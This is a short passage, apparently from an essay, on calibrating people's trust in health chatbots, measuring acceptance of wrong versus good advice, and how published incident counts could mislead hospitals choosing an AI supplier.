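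Trust can also fall too far. A patient who hears that chatbots make mistakes may stop using one to prepare questions for her doctor, which is one of its safer uses. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people's new level of trust was accurate, which is hard to measure for health advice. Where the right answer is known, as with the doctors who followed false citations, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice. A useful disclosure would reduce the first number without raising the second much.

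For companies, the equivalent test is whether the more careful ones earn more trust. A hospital that picks the supplier with the fewest published incidents could end up with the less safe model and trust it more.
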